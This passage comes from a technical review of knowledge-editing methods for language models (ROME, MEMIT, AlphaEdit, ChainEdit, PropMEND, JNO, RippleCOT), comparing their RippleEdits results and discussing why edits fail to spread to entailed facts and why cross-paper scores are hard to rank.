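Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers for each of ROME and in-context editing on three models. They sorted the answers into three groups: no effect, where the model still gave the original object; abstaining, where it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery"; and noise, where it gave another wrong object or unrelated text.

On LLaMA, the edit had no effect in 20.5% of ROME's failures, the model abstained in 45%, and the output was noise in 34.5%. For in-context editing, the shares were 11%, 71% and 18%. The pattern was the same on GPT-NeoX, where abstentions made up 40% of ROME's failures and 65% of in-context editing's. On GPT-2 XL, the two methods failed in similar ways, and noise was the most common failure for both.

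In every case at least 68% of the failures were abstentions or noise, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that edits more often introduce errors than leave the old answer in place. But the original object is the correct answer to a retention question, so a failure on one can only count as an abstention or noise. The samples probably included retention questions. If so, part of the result follows from the definitions. A breakdown by test would have been more informative.

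Abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, though it is usually less harmful and might be reasonable after a false edit, whose consequences are often unclear. This scoring also affects comparisons between models. GPT-3 scored well below LLaMA on Logical Generalization in RECENT (33.3% against 59.6%) and POPULAR (31.0% against 57.2%). Cohen and colleagues examined responses to 100 of these questions and found that GPT-3 abstained on 49% and LLaMA on 28%.

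### Whether the ranking has held

Weight editing has improved since 2023, mainly at protecting other knowledge. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added a step to MEMIT that restricts each weight change to directions that existing facts do not use. It represents existing knowledge by a matrix K₀ of keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and finds a projection matrix P such that ΔPK₀ = 0 for any change Δ. Adding ΔP instead of Δ to the weights W leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged, since (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. The equality is approximate in practice because P also keeps directions that existing facts use very slightly.

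After 2,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But AlphaEdit's objective has no term for facts that follow from an edit, so there is no obvious reason why it would update those facts better.

Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested AlphaEdit, MEMIT and their own method, SUIT, on 100 POPULAR edits. SUIT narrows the edit further by removing from the key whatever many subjects share and limiting the change in the value to two directions. It scored higher than AlphaEdit on Logical Generalization (25.7% against 21.0%) and Compositionality I (49.7% against 48.2%), but lower on Relation Specificity (50.0% against 59.7%). Both scored 100% on Subject Aliasing and Preservation and 0% on Compositionality II.

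Subject Aliasing and Compositionality II have the same answer, o\*, yet the scores were 100% and 0%. The edited models always gave that answer when the question named the subject, as in Subject Aliasing, but never when they first had to work out who the subject was, as in Compositionality II. MEMIT also scored 0% on Compositionality II, but only 13.1% on Subject Aliasing, where Cohen and colleagues had measured 100% on POPULAR with both of their models. The difference is hard to explain because Park and colleagues do not name the model they used for this test. They also left out in-context editing, so their results don't show whether it still scores highest. The results in *MetaKE* don't show this either, because its test on the full POPULAR subset with Llama 3 compares MetaKE only with AlphaEdit. MetaKE did better on five of the six tests and equally well on Subject Aliasing.

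*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) compared the methods more directly, using the same 100 edits for each on GPT-J and the newer Qwen2.5-7B. Retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt gave the best overall scores, 39.6% on GPT-J and 43.8% on Qwen. ROME scored 13.1% on GPT-J and 14.5% on Qwen, slightly below the unedited Qwen model's 15.2%. Singh's own method, INLAY, stores edits in a table outside the model and forces the model to give the stored answer when a question seems to match. It scored 22.5% on GPT-J and 28.7% on Qwen.

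The breakdown below is in percent. WISE is a method that keeps edits in a separate side memory.

| Method | GPT-J, propagation | GPT-J, retention | Qwen, propagation | Qwen, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.6 | 17.0 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| Fact retrieved into the prompt | 45.7 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| ROME | 16.6 | 6.3 | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.0 | 8.2 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| WISE | 47.7 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 32.5 |
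| INLAY | 31.3 | 5.1 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

ROME and AlphaEdit spread some edits to the facts they entail, but their retention scores were less than half those of the unedited models. On GPT-J, WISE spread edits slightly more than the prompt did, but retention fell sharply. On Qwen, it spread almost nothing. The test was also different for WISE, because its edits accumulated while the other methods started afresh for each edit.

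These scores are not comparable with those from 2023. The unedited model passes only 17% of retention questions, so the questions were clearly not limited to facts it already knew. The study is also small, comes from one independent researcher and omits MEMIT. In its favour, Singh discloses several mistakes found along the way. One setting in EasyEdit, a software library for editing experiments, restores the original weights before the model can be tested, so a tester who overlooked it would score the unedited model. Singh changed the setting and checked that each edit was in place.

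In-context editing's lead over MEMIT can shrink or disappear when the scoring rule changes. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on 2,048 RippleEdits examples, applying 16 edits at a time. They first checked whether each token of the expected answer was the model's most likely token. On GPT-J, in-context editing scored 62.6% and MEMIT 50.2%. When they instead had the model generate 20 tokens and searched the output for the answer, as RippleEdits does, in-context editing scored 47.8% and MEMIT 47.5%. On GPT-2 XL, this change moved MEMIT ahead, 49.9% to 43.3%.

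With text generation, the unedited models beat every editing method, scoring 54.3% for GPT-J and 56.2% for GPT-2 XL. This means the benchmark is not measuring editing as it should, at least without the original filter. Pohl and colleagues also read 200 answers from their four datasets and found that string matching tends to accept wrong ones. In one case, a model said that the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked in parliament, then added that he was born in Rome, and the answer was marked correct because it contained "Rome". They deliberately chose many cases where the match came late in a 64-token answer, so the problem is probably smaller at 20 tokens.

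There is also some evidence that weight edits support more reasoning than these scores suggest. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) tests ROME, MEMIT, MEND and fine-tuning on EVOKE, a dataset for measuring how far a model overfits to an edit. ROME and MEMIT had subject overfitting rates above 50% on all four models, yet the edited models showed substantial ability to combine edited facts with others. The tests used measures designed to draw out this ability and did not include RippleEdits.

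So far, stating the new fact in the prompt still scores better than ROME-style weight editing in models of about 7 billion parameters, though the margin depends on the scoring. Whether this holds for much larger models is unknown, as there appear to be no published RippleEdits scores for today's leading models or for large open ones. Large open models can be edited. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) includes edits to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but tests them on MQuAKE and two other datasets. In a separate comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the paper's training method scored higher on most measures than RippleCoT, an in-context method that adds worked examples to the prompt.

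## Why edits fail to spread, and methods built to make them spread

Weight editing changes parameters, so an edit affects another fact only to the extent that the model uses the same parameters for both. Logically connected facts don't necessarily share parameters. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, his main language should probably become Arabic, but the model may store his citizenship and his language in mostly different parameters.

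### Overlap between stored facts

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured the overlap with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability shows how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower that probability. For an edited fact x and a related fact y, each written as a question q and an answer a, their measure is the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

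GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇θ P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇θ P(a_y | q_y))

A small step of size η along the gradient for x changes the probability of y's answer by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. If GradSim is close to 1, the two probabilities rise and fall together. If it is close to 0, training on x leaves the probability of y's answer almost unchanged. ROME and MEMIT don't take steps of this kind, so GradSim is only a proxy for them.

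Qin and colleagues ran both methods on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, mostly with POPULAR edits. They sampled 50 answers to each propagation question and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the correct answer. The Pearson correlation between GradSim and propagation reached 0.85. However, the points formed two clusters, probably of successful and unsuccessful edits. Two distant clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either, so 0.85 may overstate how well it predicts the spread of a successful edit.

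Qin and colleagues also studied three other failures, which they attribute to low GradSim. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". They also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, and the gradient for that answer was much closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, edits made in one language often failed to carry over to the other, and GradSim between the two versions of a fact was close to zero. Low GradSim doesn't explain the negation failure, however, because a fact and its negation had very similar gradients, which led the edit to spread where it should not have.

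On retention questions, they found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's probability. They take this as a sign that GradSim is specific to facts that should change. But if overlap in storage causes edits to spread, it should also damage facts that ought to stay the same, so the result fits their explanation poorly.

Baser and colleagues did find a link between overlap and unintended change. Their measure, CLaRE, compares hidden states instead of gradients. For each fact, they take the hidden state h at the last token of the subject's name, in the last of the layers thought to store facts. They then compute cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) for each pair of facts. Computing h needs only part of one forward pass, and storing it takes kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a full gradient.

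They applied five weight-editing methods to three models and measured how far predictions for unedited facts moved. The Spearman rank correlation with these shifts was 0.70 to 0.92 for CLaRE and 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. The figures for Llama 3 are less certain, because the main comparison gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the shift in the model's outputs, while a layer-by-layer analysis of what should be the same pairs gives 0.62 to 0.71.

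The disagreement with Qin and colleagues may come partly from how each group measured change. Qin and colleagues used signed changes in probability, so rises and falls could cancel out, while Baser and colleagues used absolute changes. CLaRE therefore predicts how much an edit will disturb a fact, but not whether an entailed fact will take its correct new value.

The overlaps it finds are often unrelated to meaning. In GPT-J, the fact of Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. RippleEdits' retention questions would miss damage that spreads along those links.

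### Why propagation and damage occur together

Huang and colleagues examined propagation and damage together in GPT-J. They used rules to list which facts each edit should change and which it should leave alone. Then, for each of three measures, they sorted the edits into three equal groups.

The first measure was how close the edit's key was to the keys of those facts, where a key is the vector that ROME-style methods use to look up a fact. Propagation was best at moderate closeness and could fall when the keys were very close but the facts needed different new values. Damage rose steadily as the edit's key got closer to the keys of the protected facts. The second measure was gradient similarity. Higher similarity was associated with more propagation for most methods but was only weakly related to damage. The third was how tightly the protected facts' keys clustered. Tighter clusters were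 associated with more damage and no comparable gain in propagation.

ROME's formula suggests one reason edits fail to spread. An edit mostly affects keys similar to the edited one, and these probably belong to other facts about the same subject, most of which should stay the same. Many of the facts that should change belong to other subjects. If an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, for example, Carminowe's siblings should change too, but his key may be far from Prince's. This would explain why ROME did badly on both Logical Generalization and Relation Specificity.

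All three studies are correlational, as their authors acknowledge. None changed the overlap between two facts to see whether propagation changed with it.

### ChainEdit: edit the entailed facts as well

ChainEdit doesn't rely on the model to spread an edit. It works out some of the entailed facts in advance and edits them too. *ChainEdit* describes the following steps:

1. Sample 10,000 Wikidata triples for each relation and look for other relations, or chains of two or three, that often connect the same entities. This produced 3,120 candidate rules.
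2. Turn each rule into a sentence, such as one stating that a person's mother is their father's spouse, and have the language model judge it. Keep the rules it rates "True" or "Usually True".
3. Rewrite each rule as an instruction for editing. If an edit gives S the father O, the instruction is to add the triple (S, Mother, O's spouse).
4. Ask the model for any missing entity. If the edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the model completes "The spouse of Carol is" with "Mary", which gives (Alice, Mother, Mary).
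5. Apply the original edit and the derived ones together.

With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ChainEdit raised Logical Generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%, but edit success fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. ChainEdit often produces several edits to the same subject, which MEMIT handles badly. MEMIT-Merge, a variant that addresses this problem, kept edit success at 98.2% with a similar gain in Logical Generalization. With ordinary fine-tuning, ChainEdit raised Logical Generalization from 19.2% to 65.5% with no loss of edit success.

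Other scores rose much less or fell. With MEMIT, the combined score for the two composition tests rose from 34.3% to 37.4%, and Subject Aliasing fell from 75.7% to 65.8%. We would expect this if ChainEdit mainly inserts answers. Once it has added Alice's new mother as a second edit, a question about her mother only tests whether that edit worked.

The rules also come from Wikidata, the source of RippleEdits, and target the relations that the benchmark uses. They are therefore likely to resemble the rules that Cohen and colleagues wrote by hand, and the method might do less well on facts that Wikidata's relations don't capture. *ChainEdit* acknowledges that the mined rules can miss logical relationships and that the number of edits could grow exponentially as rules are added. Still, someone who needs to update a model may not care whether the model inferred a fact or was given it directly.

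### PropMEND: train the update to spread

Like MEND, PropMEND uses a trained network to adjust gradients, but it changes the training objective. MEND's network is trained to make the edited model answer a paraphrase of the edit correctly, while PropMEND's is trained to make it answer propagation questions correctly.

In each training step, the method computes the gradient of −log p_W(f), where f is the new fact as a sentence and W the model's weights. The network adjusts this gradient, and applying the result gives new weights W̃. Liu, Durrett and Choi then train the network to minimise

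L = c·Lₑ + L_loc

Lₑ = −(1/P) Σᵢ log p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ)

L_loc = KL(p_W(· | x_loc) ‖ p_W̃(· | x_loc))

Here qᵢ is one of the P questions about the edit's consequences, and aᵢ is its answer. L_loc measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions for an unrelated question, x_loc. The constant c, typically 0.1, balances the two terms. After training, the network can make a new edit from the sentence f alone.

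The results below are for Llama-3.2-1B on RippleEdits, in percent.

| Method | Propagation, verbatim | Propagation, other | Retention, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Continued pretraining | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEND, standard settings | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |

PropMEND was the only weight-editing method that greatly improved results on the non-verbatim propagation questions, where it matched placing the fact in the prompt. However, the 1-billion-parameter model used the prompt poorly, answering only 36.7% of verbatim questions correctly even though the prompt contained the answer.

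PropMEND's retention score is also suspicious. It was 7.7 points higher than the unedited model's, but an edit about one fact should not teach the model other facts about the subject. The network may have learned general patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers, which could also explain some of the propagation gain.

To test this more carefully, Liu, Durrett and Choi built Controlled RippleEdit. Each edit is a short invented story that links a fictional person or company to three well-known entities. For example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and later lived in China. The model has to name the currency of the country where he was born. The dataset uses 189 entities and 38 relations, chosen because models already know the relevant facts. Some test sets contain entities or relations absent from PropMEND's training data. The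 questions all resemble Compositionality I, so the dataset doesn't test logical rules.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percent. The larger version used a network with 3.4 billion parameters instead of 163 million, and 30,000 training examples instead of 4,000.

| Test set | No edit | Fact in the prompt | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 98.5 |
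| New entities | 6.8 | 59.4 | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 58.6 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| New entities and relations | 9.1 | 51.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 |

Scaling up nearly solved the familiar cases but did not improve results on the hardest ones. PropMEND seems to learn to spread particular kinds of facts, with only a little general ability to spread new ones. With the prompt, accuracy fell much less on unfamiliar material.

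The training objective matters. When Liu, Durrett and Choi replaced the propagation questions with paraphrases in a smaller version of PropMEND, accuracy on the familiar cases fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. This is stronger evidence than the correlations above because they changed only the objective and kept the rest of the method the same. They tested only single edits and short answers, and in a preliminary study PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse.

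### JNO: plan changed and protected facts together

Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO) extends ChainEdit's approach to protect nearby facts. Huang and colleagues use ChainEdit's procedure to list the facts that should change, then prompt a language model for facts about the same subject that should not. For example, if an edit changes the US president, the first lady should change but the capital and currency should stay the same.

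Before changing any weights, JNO looks for a value vector vᵢ for each fact to be edited, including the original edit (i = 0) and its m entailed facts. It minimises

L = Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes each value produce its new object, oᵢ*. The second term limits how far each value moves from its current position, Wkᵢ, where kᵢ is the fact's key. The weight dᵢ is the highest absolute cosine similarity between kᵢ and any protected fact's key, so the limit is stricter where damage is more likely.

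The third term keeps values close together when their keys are close, with sᵢⱼ = 1/(‖kᵢ − kⱼ‖² + ε), where ε is a small constant. It does this because a single new matrix, Ŵ, has to produce all the values. Since vᵢ − vⱼ = Ŵ(kᵢ − kⱼ), very different values for nearly identical keys would require a matrix with very large effects.

JNO then checks whether the planned values produce the right objects. It abandons the edit if the original fact fails or if more than one entailed fact does. Otherwise it writes the values into the model with an update like AlphaEdit's, which protects existing knowledge.

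The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after 839 POPULAR edits, made in batches of 10 without undoing earlier ones. "Best other method" is the highest score in each column among the nine methods that Huang and colleagues compared with JNO.

| Method | Edit success | Logical Generalization | Compositionality I and II | Subject Aliasing | Relation Specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
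| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
| Best other method | 99.2 | 63.1 | 49.3 | 68.5 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| JNO without second term | 94.8 | 70.8 | 56.3 | 71.5 | 56.1 | 44.6 |
| JNO without third term | 95.0 | 61.2 | 47.4 | 62.7 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| JNO without the check | 98.9 | 66.4 | 52.5 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 57.2 |

Removing the second term mainly hurts retention, and removing the third mainly hurts propagation. The effect of the check is harder to explain. It blocked only 31 of the 839 edits, yet it raised Logical Generalization by 5.7 points. Huang and colleagues point out that edits accumulate, so blocking one also affects those that follow. Even so, a few bad edits would have to do a lot of damage for blocking them to produce a gain this large. Without the check, JNO's lead on Logical Generalization shrinks to 3.3 points, and JNO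 falls slightly behind the best other method on Subject Aliasing.

Huang and colleagues also chose JNO's main settings by comparing scores on RippleEdits with Llama 3, the benchmark and model used in the table, which probably inflated its scores. They say they did not use the benchmark's questions to build the lists of facts, but rules mined from Wikidata can produce the same facts that the questions test. They suggest holding out some of the facts that should change as a stronger test of generalisation.

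### RippleCOT: worked examples in the prompt

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, try to improve in-context editing without changing any weights. They add five worked examples to the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning that connects them and an answer. They choose examples whose questions resemble the one the model has to answer.

On RippleEdits, RippleCOT's worked examples raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 82.0% with the plain "Imagine that" prompt to 89.8%. Adding "Think step by step" instead of the examples lowered it to 43.2%. On GPT-J, RippleCOT scored 47.5%, compared with 26.1% for the plain prompt and the 48.4% listed for ROME and 50.2% for MEMIT. Zhao and colleagues did most of their testing on MQuAKE and also took the worked examples from it.

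### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

MEMIT's score on Logical Generalization depends heavily on who ran the test:

| Source | Model | Facts edited | Earlier edits | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ChainEdit* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | New fact only | Undone | 18.6 |
| *ChainEdit* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | New fact and entailed facts | Undone | 58.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | New fact and neighbouring facts | Kept | 58.3 |
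| Liu, Durrett and Choi | Llama-3.2-1B | New fact only | Undone | 13.8 |

Huang and colleagues gave every method the same neighbouring facts to edit, so that any advantage for JNO would come from how it planned the edits. This is a reasonable way to compare methods within one paper, but it makes their "MEMIT" close to what *ChainEdit* calls MEMIT with ChainEdit, and the two scores are almost the same (58.3% and 58.7%). Most of the gap between JNO's 72.1% and plain MEMIT's 18.6% therefore comes from editing the entailed facts directly, rather than from JNO's planning.

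This may not be the whole explanation. In their earlier analysis of GPT-J, Huang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit only the new fact, and 58.2% of the dependent facts took their correct new values. When MEMIT edited the neighbouring facts as well, it scored 56.5% on Logical Generalization. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but if editing the neighbours were the main reason edits spread, we would expect the second figure to be clearly higher.

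AlphaEdit's scores vary in the same way. Park, Kim and Jo measured 21.0% on Logical Generalization with 100 POPULAR edits, while Huang and colleagues report 60.5% on Llama 3. ChainEdit's apparent benefit also varies, from 40.1 points when added to MEMIT in its own paper to 2.2 points when added to AlphaEdit in Huang and colleagues' test, where AlphaEdit was already editing the neighbouring facts. Huang and colleagues did not test PropMEND, so their results cannot show whether JNO or PropMEND spreads edits better.
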